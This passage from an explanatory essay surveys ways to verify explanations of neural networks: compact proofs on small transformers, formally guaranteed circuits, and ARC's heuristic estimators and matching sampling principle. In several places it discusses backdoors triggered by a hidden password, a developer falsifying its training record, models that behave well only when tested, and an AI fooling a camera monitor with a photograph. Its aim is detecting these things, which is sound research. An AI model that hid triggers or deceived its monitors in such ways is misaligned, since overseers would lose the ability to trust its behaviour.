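The verifier must also allow for whatever the explanation leaves out. In causal scrubbing, omitted effects can cancel out, but a compact proof uses their worst-case values, which Gross and colleagues call *pessimal ablation*. Suppose one head adds 10 to the right word's score, and the explanation omits two other parts that each contribute between −3 and 3. Scrubbing may give an average of 10, but a proof can guarantee only 10 − 3 − 3 = 4. Errors that cancel can no longer make a false explanation look better, but the guarantee may be far below the true value.

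### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on very small transformers with one layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. The input is a sequence of *K* numbers from 0 to 63, and the model must output the largest. For the main experiments, they set *K* = 4 and trained 151 models. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of all sequences.

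According to the explanation, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The order of the numbers and the direct path that bypasses the head hardly matter.

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, without using any of this. A vocabulary of *v* numbers gives *v*ᴷ sequences of length *K*, so each extra position multiplies the count by *v*, which is 64 here.

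A shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position. An average can't be worse than its worst element, so the verifier can test the smaller numbers one at a time. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the sequence 12, 50, 31, 40, it checks those made from 50, 40 and 12 and those made from 50, 40 and 31. If the model gets all of these right, it must also get the original right. The attention weights depend on one another, so the real proof needs a more careful version of this argument. Order hardly matters, so the verifier also loses little by assuming the worst order instead of trying each one. The number of combinations of three numbers grows as *v*³, so this is the cubic proof.

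Sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every possible third number. If the largest number leads by 3, it gets about 41 times as much attention as any smaller one (3.4 cubed, using the unrounded figure), so the exact values of the smaller numbers matter little. The verifier can treat every number that is at least a set gap below the largest as if it were the worst of them. It counts sequences whose runner-up is closer than that as wrong, which excluded about 6.9 per cent of sequences in one model.

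The best gap varies from case to case, and finding all the gaps in the obvious way takes longer than the brute-force proof. But a table of gaps, like a factorisation, is hard to find and easy to check, so the verifier can accept one from anyone. A wrong gap only lowers the bound. If the gap is too small, the check fails and the verifier counts none of the sequences concerned, and if it is too large, the check succeeds but covers fewer sequences.

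The verifier can also save computation on the attention scores. Normally it would compute a table with a score for every pair of last number and attended number. The rows of this table are nearly identical, because the scores depend almost entirely on the attended number, so the verifier can use a single list of 64 scores and add an allowance for error.

The table gives averages over the 151 models, with *d* standing for the length of the residual stream, which is 32:

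| Proof | What the verifier no longer computes | Growth of the cost | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | – | *v*ᴷ⁺¹*Kd* | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Mixtures of smaller numbers, different orders | *v*³*K*² | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Each possible third number | *v*²*K*² + *v*²*d* | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Low-rank attention | The full table of attention scores | *v*²*K*² + *vd*² + *v*²*d* | 4 million | 67.5% |
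| Quadratic attention | Any product of the attention matrices | *v*²*K*² + *vd* + *v*²*d* | 2 million | 31.6% |

The brute-force result is the true accuracy. Even the weakest bound in the table is well above the accuracy of a trivial program that always answers 63, which is about 6 per cent.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, 100 of them sub-cubic. They trained another 604 models, most of them on longer sequences. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1 per cent for *K* = 5, 91.4 per cent for *K* = 10 and 88.4 per cent for *K* = 20. Brute force on sequences of 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, more than any computer could ever carry out.

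The bound also depends on how the verifier combines worst cases. Suppose one component adds a number from 0 to 63 to a score and another subtracts the same number. The sum is always zero, but a verifier that takes the minimum of each component separately gets 0 − 63 = −63. If it first moves the part they share from one component to the other, it gets zero. A change of this kind raised the average sub-cubic bound from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent without changing the explanation of the model. A bound can therefore be loose because of a poor proof even when the explanation is correct.

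### Understanding, length and tightness

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by counting its *unexplained dimensions*, the values the verifier still has to work out case by case because the explanation doesn't determine them. The brute-force proof has about a billion, one for each possible answer to each sequence. The cubic proof has about 16,000, and the sub-cubic proofs in the table have 4,000 to 8,000, so shorter proofs generally used more understanding.

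The evidence for this comes mainly from the large differences between the types of proof. Within the sub-cubic group, the low-rank proof leaves about half as many dimensions unexplained as the basic one but takes about twice as many operations. The researchers also designed all the proofs around one explanation, so the comparison doesn't show that every short proof requires understanding.

Their other main finding is that, with the proof strategy fixed, models that fit the explanation more closely tended to get tighter bounds. The low-rank proofs treat the table of attention scores as a single repeated pattern. The ratio of the table's first singular value to its second, which averaged about 620, measures how accurate this is, with higher ratios meaning a closer fit. In the strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41 per cent of the variation among the 151 models, and for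 22 to 42 per cent in the other sets of models. A bound therefore partly measures how faithful the explanation is.

Across strategies, the pattern reverses, and proofs that use more understanding of the model give weaker bounds because they also simplify it more. A user can't rank explanations by their bounds alone, since brute force would always rank first. A fair comparison uses bounds from proofs of similar length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to evaluate explanations because the method accounts for many qualities of a good explanation.

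### Small errors with no structure

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each, which left remainders that look like noise. In the model they examined most closely, the product of these remainders changes the difference between two scores by less than 1.85. On the same scale, the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the error is harmless. But the verifier can establish this only by multiplying out the matrices, which is the work that a shorter proof avoids. The cheaper methods allow for much larger errors:

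| How the verifier bounds the error | Error it has to allow for |
|---|---|
| Multiplies out all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Multiplies them in pairs, then assumes the worst | 5.67 |
| Multiplies together the most that each matrix can amplify a vector | 43 |
| Assumes the worst at each matrix in turn | 97 |
| Multiplies together the overall sizes of the matrices (their Frobenius norms) | 2,732 |

Each matrix amplifies some directions more than others. In the worst case, the input that one matrix amplifies most comes out in the direction that the next one amplifies most, and so on through all four. Noise seldom lines up like this, but a proof has to cover the case where it does.

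Each step of a lead is worth 7, so an error of 97 could outweigh a lead of about 14. The largest of four random numbers leads the next largest by more than 14 in only about 37 per cent of sequences, which helps explain why the quadratic proof guarantees 31.6 per cent. An error of 2,732 could outweigh any possible lead, so a proof that allowed for it would guarantee almost nothing.

Large networks have many more matrices and layers in which such errors could build up. Gross and colleagues call this a key obstacle and suspect that, in many cases, there is no short, understandable reason why the errors stay small. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded their research, but its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's estimate for the same kind of model, which approximates the errors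 instead of bounding them, came much closer to the true accuracy.

### Modular addition and group operations

The models that find the largest number have no MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer transformers that have an MLP with 512 neurons. These models add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had found that such a model represents numbers as angles, so that sums wrap around at 59. For inputs *a* and *b*, the model's score for a possible answer *c* depends on cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) for a few frequencies *k*, which is largest when *c* is right. But those researchers had established what the MLP contributes only by running it on every input.

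Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] · cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The integral runs from −π to π, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each neuron has its own angle φ and contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so the widths and positions of the rectangles bound the error for all inputs at once. The verifier can therefore go through the neurons once instead of running them on all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

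For the four frequencies of the main model, the proved limits on the relative error were 0.48 to 0.70, while the actual errors were 0.03 to 0.05. A limit below 1 is informative, but these are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. They also apply only to the integral, not to the accuracy of the whole model. The explanation requires the input and output frequencies to match in every neuron, which was true of only 100 of 151 models.

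Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. Their networks learned to combine two elements of a group, for example to work out the effect of shuffling five objects in one way and then in another. This is the task on which the two research teams in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example disagreed. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. To test their explanation, the verifier does the following for each pair of inputs:

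1. It uses an idealised network, built from the explanation, and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others.
2. It calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
3. It counts the pair as correct if the lead is too large for this difference to overturn. If the right answer leads by 10 and the difference could reduce the lead by at most 3, it must still win.

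According to the explanation, the scores have a symmetry that makes the idealised lead the same for every pair, so it needs calculating only once. The resulting verifier ran three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the models. Wu and colleagues couldn't get any useful bound from the earlier explanations alone.

This is good evidence that the new explanation captures more of the mechanism in the models with high bounds. It is weaker evidence against the earlier explanations, because Wu and colleagues wrote the verifiers for those too, and translating them better might have given better bounds. The saving is modest for a task with only 14,400 possible inputs.

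### Circuits with guarantees

A proof can also show that a circuit behaves like the full network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) requires the circuit's output to stay within a fixed distance of the network's for every input in a small continuous region around each chosen image. Testing a finite sample can't establish this, because each region contains infinitely many images.

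Their method joins the network and a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same image. An existing program for verifying neural networks, α,β-CROWN, then tries to prove that the two outputs can never differ by more than the limit. The search starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search with a check on sampled images:

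| Images | Average circuit size, sampled check | Average circuit size, proof | Sampled circuits that met the guarantee | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

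All the circuits found with proofs necessarily met the guarantee, because the search rejects any removal it can't prove safe. The guarantee added only one to three components on average, and most circuits found with the sampled check failed to meet it.

Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit still matches the network for every replacement activation in a continuous range, which addresses the worry that a circuit's score may depend on which replacement is used. These circuits had up to about 66 filters and took up to 90 minutes each. Hadad and colleagues worked with small image classifiers, and they acknowledge that current verification methods remain limited for the most advanced models.

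Hadad and colleagues also show why it is hard to tell whether a circuit is as small as possible. Suppose three components output *y*, *x* and *x*, each either 0 or 1, and the network's answer is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of *x* cancel, so the answer is always *y*. Removing only one copy breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves the answer unchanged. A search that removes one component at a time would therefore keep all three, and an explainer could present the two copies of *x* as essential. They prove that this can't happen if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid, and they give conditions under which their guarantees have this property.

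### What a valid bound leaves to trust

The guarantee has to cover the property that matters to the user. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent accuracy allows the model to be wrong on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and a hidden behaviour could occur on some of them. A user could ask which groups of inputs the verifier certified and treat the rest with caution. For language models, even stating the property is difficult. "Harmless advice" has no exact definition, unlike the largest of four numbers, so a proof would have to use a measurable substitute.

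The guarantee also applies only to the chosen inputs. Gross and colleagues weight all sequences equally. They can change the weights to match another distribution, but the bound may be poor if the verifier does badly on the sequences that become common. Hadad and colleagues' guarantees cover only images close to particular ones.

The mathematical argument of Gross and colleagues is about exact real numbers, but computers round their results. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can bound the rounding error, but leave this to future work. They also only sketch the proof of the main theorem behind the sub-cubic bounds. Hadad and colleagues' results depend on α,β-CROWN being correct, and such a program can contain an error that nobody notices, as the LEDA checker for matchings did.

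A correct proof doesn't certify the English description that comes with it. The sub-cubic verifier uses only the weights and the table of gaps, so an explainer could submit an excellent table with the false description "the head looks for prime numbers" and get the same bound as with a true one. An automatic search for short proofs might also miss facts that people want to know. Gross and colleagues saw in the attention scores that the preference for larger numbers rises almost linearly, but their proof didn't need this fact, so they wouldn't expect such a search to report it.

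The modular addition models are a real example of a valid bound alongside an incomplete explanation. The integral gives a formula for the model's scores, but a formula from earlier research fitted the actual scores better, with an *R*² of 0.98 against 0.86. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to weaker secondary frequencies in the neurons, which help the model when the integral's contribution is small. The limits on the integration error were valid with or without this discovery. Before relying on a particular sentence of an explanation, a user therefore has to check whether the verifier's program used it and whether the bound would have been worse if the sentence had been false.

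## Heuristic arguments, a standard between proof and testing

A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions nobody has evidence for. A *heuristic argument* assumes that parts don't interact unless somebody has pointed out that they do. It gives an estimate instead of a guarantee, and anyone can revise it by pointing out an interaction it missed. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use such arguments to estimate how often a network would do something disastrous, even if that happens too rarely for random tests to find it.

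### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a rule that mathematicians already use informally. If we know nothing about how two quantities *X* and *Y* are related, our best guess for the average of their product is the product of their averages:

E[*XY*] ≈ E[*X*] · E[*Y*]

In the same way, the best guess for the probability that two events both happen is the product of their probabilities.

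The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. Treating "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" as independent gives about *N*/(ln *N*)² twin primes up to *N*, so there should be infinitely many, though nobody has proved this. The two events aren't quite independent, because if *x* is an odd prime then *x* + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent.

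The only primes that differ by 1 are 2 and 3, because one number in any such pair must be even. Yet the same reasoning predicts, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many such pairs. Christiano and colleagues stress that such probabilities account only for chance, not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a dependence.

Some dependences are much harder to notice. The equation *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, but the presumption of independence predicts that it has some, including about three with values up to a million. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are no large ones. Finding no solutions up to a million would have been only weak evidence that the estimate was wrong,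 since the estimate gave that result a 5 per cent chance.

Christiano and colleagues want to turn this kind of reasoning into a program, which they call a *heuristic estimator*. It takes a claim and a set of arguments and always returns a number, even if the set is empty, whereas a proof checker returns "true", "false" or "don't know". The estimator takes a set because a later argument can undermine an earlier one.

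They list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, irrelevant arguments shouldn't change its estimates, and given a proof that a quantity is never negative, it shouldn't give a negative estimate for that quantity. They knew of no estimator with all six properties. One of their own attempts, which tracked only the correlations that an argument mentioned, sometimes estimated a negative average for a squared number.

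### Events too rare to sample

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of what structure can add. Suppose a detector classifies a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

About three million samples, a million for each condition, are enough to roughly estimate the three probabilities. An experimenter who didn't know about the three conditions would need about 10¹⁸ samples to observe the event at all.

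ARC calls this *low-probability estimation* and wants to use it in training. One process would look for inputs on which catastrophes are most likely, and another would train the model to avoid those catastrophes. Both need an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and random sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

The estimate depends entirely on the conditions being independent. Suppose a secret password makes all three hold at once, and one input in a billion contains it. The true probability is then about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. The password hardly changes the probability of each condition, and three million samples have only about a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. An explainer that left out the password would therefore almost always pass this check, as it would the earlier tests on ordinary text. But if someone else found the password's effect in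 the network, they could add it as a further argument, correcting the estimate.

### Estimating errors instead of bounding them

ARC's estimate for the transformers that find the largest of several numbers roughly follows the analysis in the cubic proof. The estimate comes closer to the true accuracy than the proof does because it approximates the errors instead of bounding them.

For example, suppose a calculation leaves out 100 small errors, each between −1 and 1. A proof has to allow for a total of 100. If the errors are independent and spread evenly over that range, their total has a standard deviation of only about 5.8 and almost never exceeds 20. But if they share a cause that pushes them all to 1, the total is 100, and an estimate that assumed independence will be far too optimistic. A heuristic estimate can therefore exceed the true accuracy, unlike a proved lower bound.

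ARC accepts this risk because it is usually very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no known reason to expect any other share. ARC hopes that a thorough search for structure can make an estimate reliable without such a proof.

### Surprise accounting

A verifier also needs a way to compare explanations. ARC proposes *surprise accounting*, which measures how surprising a behaviour still is after someone has explained it:

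total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

Both parts are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. Every detail that could have been otherwise adds bits to the explanation, so a detail is worth including only if it reduces the surprise of the behaviour by more bits than it adds.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. The circuit outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs. If each output were a coin toss, this would be a surprise of 256 bits. An explainer might first notice that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. This detail costs one bit and reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. The explainer can then look for patterns that link the two halves of the circuit:

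| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also that every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The last explanation amounts to a proof. It shows that one half of the circuit always gives the opposite answer to the other half, so one of the two inputs to the OR is always true. The two explanations above it don't prove the result, but they still get credit for making it less surprising. ARC built the circuit by negating a random half, so it knows a better explanation is very unlikely.

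The same score could guide an automatic search for explanations, which ARC suggests running while the network trains. If the network has memorised some facts, a list of those facts is a good enough explanation as long as no other explanation has a lower total score.

Surprise accounting discourages an explainer from adding arbitrary details, but it measures surprise only for the behaviour that somebody asked about. If the question is why a neuron responds to contracts, mentioning a password that never appears in contracts would add bits to the explanation without explaining that response, so the best-scoring explanation would leave the password out.

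### The matching sampling principle

Until 2025, ARC had no clear standard for whether a heuristic estimate was accurate enough. It then adopted random sampling as the benchmark. Suppose we want the average output of a network *M* on random inputs *x*. Averaging its outputs on 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² · Var[*M*(*x*)]. With ε = 0.01, for example, this takes 10,000 runs.

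The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that an estimator *G* can always do as well by reading the parameters and a short explanation π. In its first version, the principle requires that

(*G*(θ, π, ε) − E[*M*(*x*)])² ≤ ε² · Var[*M*(*x*)].

Up to constant factors, *G* must take no longer than sampling would, and π must be no longer than the list of parameters.

*G* must also be *mechanistic*, meaning it must deduce its estimate from the network's structure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of this but gives an example. Suppose the known structure suggests an average output of 0, and *G* then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Random sampling would give an estimate close to 1. A mechanistic estimator should return only 100/2ⁿ, because the known structure gives no reason to expect the other inputs to behave like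 those 100. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation of that fact to exist, and *G* can return 1 after receiving it.

Another example shows why ARC thinks that *G* can match sampling. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits and an average output of 0.49 instead of the expected 0.5. Detecting the difference takes about 10,000 random samples. Suppose also that only the first ten bits affect the output, and that 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations happen to produce a 1. Given an explanation that the other 90 bits don't matter, *G* can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact average with about a tenth of the work.

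However, under the first version of the principle, the explainer could write the average output into π and *G* could copy it. This would satisfy the accuracy and time requirements without explaining anything.

ARC's repair is to ask questions that the explainer can't answer in advance. The network now takes two inputs, a context *c* and a remainder *x*. The explainer has to submit π before anyone draws *c* at random, and *G* then estimates the average output over *x* for that particular *c*. The requirement becomes

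E*c*[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E*x*[*M*(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² · E*c*[Var*x*[*M*(*c*, *x*)]],

where E*c* is the average over contexts and E*x* the average over remainders. For a language model, *c* might be the beginning of a prompt and *x* the rest. If *c* has 300 bits, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible questions, far too many for π to list the answers.

This solves the copying problem, but the requirement averages error over contexts, so it allows large errors in rare ones. Suppose one context in a million contains a password, and *G* returns 0 there when the right answer is 1. This raises the average squared error by only one millionth. If the network's output typically has a variance of 0.25, requiring *G* to match the accuracy of 10,000 samples still allows an average squared error 25 times that large. ARC doesn't require accuracy in every context because a context could encode an arbitrarily complicated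 program, which π could not have explained in advance.

People don't need to be able to read the explanation, π. ARC expects most of the structure in a large network to be too complex for anyone to understand fully, so π would be in a formal language and could be as long and obscure as the network itself. Since an algorithm processes π, nobody has to decide what counts as "legal language". But the user receives only an estimate and can't check π for suspicious omissions.

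### Faster than sampling on random networks

ARC achieved more than the principle requires for one kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies untrained networks with random weights, made up only of MLP layers with *n* neurons each. The task is to estimate such a network's average output from its weights when the inputs are drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

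They used *cumulant propagation*, a method from the 2022 paper. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure how far the distribution is from Gaussian, and they are all zero if it is exactly Gaussian. For two quantities,

E[*XY*] = E[*X*] · E[*Y*] + Cov(*X*, *Y*),

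so the presumption of independence amounts to leaving out the covariance. This can be a serious mistake. If *z* has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, treating the two factors of *z*² as independent gives an average of 0 × 0 = 0, when the correct average is 1. Tracking the variance corrects this.

The algorithm works through the network one layer at a time:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the input. Every variance is 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
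2. When the network multiplies by a matrix of weights, the algorithm calculates how this changes the cumulants.
3. When the network applies its nonlinear function, the algorithm approximates that function with a polynomial and estimates the new cumulants.
4. After the last layer, it returns the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated averages.

The user chooses *K*, the highest order of cumulant to track. Wu and colleagues found that the average squared error shrinks roughly as 1/*n*ᴷ in networks of large width *n*, so with *K* = 3, doubling the width cuts the error to about an eighth. They had to use a separate treatment for cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once, because these don't shrink as the network gets wider. When they removed both this and one other adjustment, the error stopped shrinking with width.

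Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach an average squared error of about ε², where *n* is the network's width. The best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε², so it is faster by a factor of *n*, apart from constants that depend on the depth. Wu and colleagues proved this for polynomial activation functions and small errors (ε² of order 1/*n*² or less).

*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports experiments with the more common ReLU function. In networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the algorithm beat sampling over a very wide range of compute, sometimes reaching the same error with less than 1/100 of the arithmetic operations. The advantage was around 1,000-fold with two hidden layers, but with eight layers and *K* = 4 the algorithm did worse than sampling. These comparisons count operations,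 and the algorithm often took longer to run than sampling because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise the code.

Wu and colleagues also tested low-probability estimation. They replaced the last nonlinear function with one that gives 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of a rare event. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which so few samples would almost certainly miss, its typical error was under 30 per cent of the true probability. It continued to beat sampling and the other methods tried until the probabilities were almost 100 times smaller.

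This experiment is strong evidence that a program can estimate the probability of some rare events without observing one. But these events are rare because many random contributions seldom add up to a large value, and nobody planted a trigger in the networks, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would find a password that unlocks hidden behaviour.

### From random to trained networks

Training adds structure that the algorithm isn't designed to handle. The low-order cumulants of a random network contain most of the information that matters, but training can make a few particular high-order cumulants important, and there are far too many to track them all. The Alignment Research Center compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The missing step is a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. The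 estimator would then use the explanation to choose which high-order cumulants to track.

ARC has stated a version of the matching sampling principle called "train and explain". An explaining algorithm observes the whole training run and builds the explanation π as training proceeds, taking about as much time as the training itself. If this worked, producing a model and its explanation would take about twice as much computation as training the model alone.

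Results on trained networks are still preliminary. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained, but hadn't solved the problem. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random. Wu and colleagues leave larger trained networks to future work.

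Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2022 and 2026 papers, returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He thinks it very likely that all neural network behaviour has explanations of this kind, but more likely than not that finding them is much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

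### True arguments chosen to mislead

An explainer can distort a heuristic estimate without stating anything false. Suppose a quantity is the sum of 100 terms, of which 50 are +1 and 50 are −1, so the sum is 0. An estimator with no information about the terms treats each as 0 on average and correctly estimates 0. Now the explainer proves that 50 of the terms are +1 and leaves out the rest. Every proof is valid, but the estimator still treats the other 50 terms as 0, so its estimate rises to 50.

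Christiano and colleagues use a similar three-term example to argue that no estimator can avoid this problem. Even an honest search will sometimes find arguments that happen to make an estimate worse, and they expect that anyone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find some. In some cases, an explainer that keeps choosing misleading arguments can prevent the estimate from ever settling on a reasonable value.

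They propose a standard that an estimator should meet despite this. For a well-founded estimate, such as the one for twin primes, there should be an argument that keeps the result close to the right value whatever other arguments anyone adds. In the example with 100 terms, proving that the other 50 terms are negative would return the estimate to 0, and no further argument could then move it.

Christiano and colleagues also suggest limiting the length of such a reply based on the combined length of the claim and the misleading argument, because a reply enormously longer than the misleading argument would be useless in practice. They doubt that this fully solves the problem. Even a short reply helps only if somebody finds it, just as the rival in causal scrubbing has to find what a hypothesis left out.

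ARC assumes that every mathematical fact has an adequate heuristic explanation. This assumption, which it calls the *no-coincidence principle*, corresponds to completeness. ARC offers less on soundness, which here means resistance to misleading arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. This would rule out estimators with a bias they could detect and correct, but it wouldn't expose an omission for which the estimator has no evidence.

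The matching sampling principle doesn't require the estimator to check the explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) defends this with the example of a training process that tries many random sets of parameters and keeps one with an unusually high average output. An explaining algorithm that observed this selection can report that the parameters are unusual, but it has no short proof, so the estimator has to accept the report without checking it. ARC also considered a version in which the estimator could check such claims. That version would multiply the estimator's allowed time by the number of parameters (a billion for a billion-parameter network), and ARC doesn't expect this to be feasible.

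The "train and explain" version therefore only helps a developer who runs the explaining algorithm during its own training run and can rely on the algorithm's accuracy guarantee, if ARC finds one. An outside auditor who receives a finished network and an explanation has no such guarantee. Wu and colleagues think that estimating the outputs of networks chosen by an adversary will probably require access to the process that selected them. But a company that planted a backdoor could falsify the record of that process.

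The auditor could still choose questions after the explainer has committed to π and check the estimator's answers against random samples. This would expose an explanation that is often wrong about common events. It couldn't confirm an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸, and even testing whether two of the three one-in-a-million conditions are independent would take roughly 10¹² samples.

### What needs no explanation

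A language model that reads "Barack" will often predict "Obama". The names go together because of history rather than anything in the network, so an explanation of the network has to accept the pairing as a fact about the training data. But if explainers may accept any regularity without explaining it, they could also accept "the model behaves well whenever somebody asks it to". That would hide the difference between a model that is well behaved and one that behaves well only when it detects a test.

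ARC used to hope that a good scoring rule would separate the two kinds of fact. It now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to accept basic facts only about data whose source is unknown. It would also prefer basic facts that are simple. "Obama follows Barack" takes very little to specify, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The distinction is plausible, but ARC has not tested it and plans to do so only after it can explain networks in fully specified settings, such as a game or a Python interpreter.

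The search for explanations could also waste time on theories the model never learned. Suppose a model has learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. A search that rewards deeper explanations might try to derive both facts from a theory of gravity, and run out of time before it reached anything dangerous. ARC proposes that π describe only the structure that training put into the model, while the estimator handles unstructured details by spending more time on them. Nobody then has to decide which behaviours deserve an explanation, but the task is larger because π has to account for all of the model's learned structure.

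An estimate with an error of one in a million can't distinguish a catastrophe with a probability of 10⁻⁹ from one that never happens. For moderately rare events, the 2026 algorithm's error was small relative to the probability, but only in random networks, and the algorithm became less accurate as the events became rarer.

ARC would also use explanations for *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which could help when a model deceives the detector itself. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and cameras show that the diamond is still there. ARC would build an explanation of why the cameras show a diamond during training. In later use, a monitor would raise an alarm if the cameras showed a diamond for some other reason, such as a photograph in front of the lens, even if nobody had thought of that possibility in advance.

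The monitor would need a rule for what counts as a different reason. If the rule is too strict, a new lamp in the vault could set off a false alarm. If it is too loose, the explanation might be that a competent system is acting to make the cameras show a diamond, which is also true when the system has put a photograph of the diamond in front of them.
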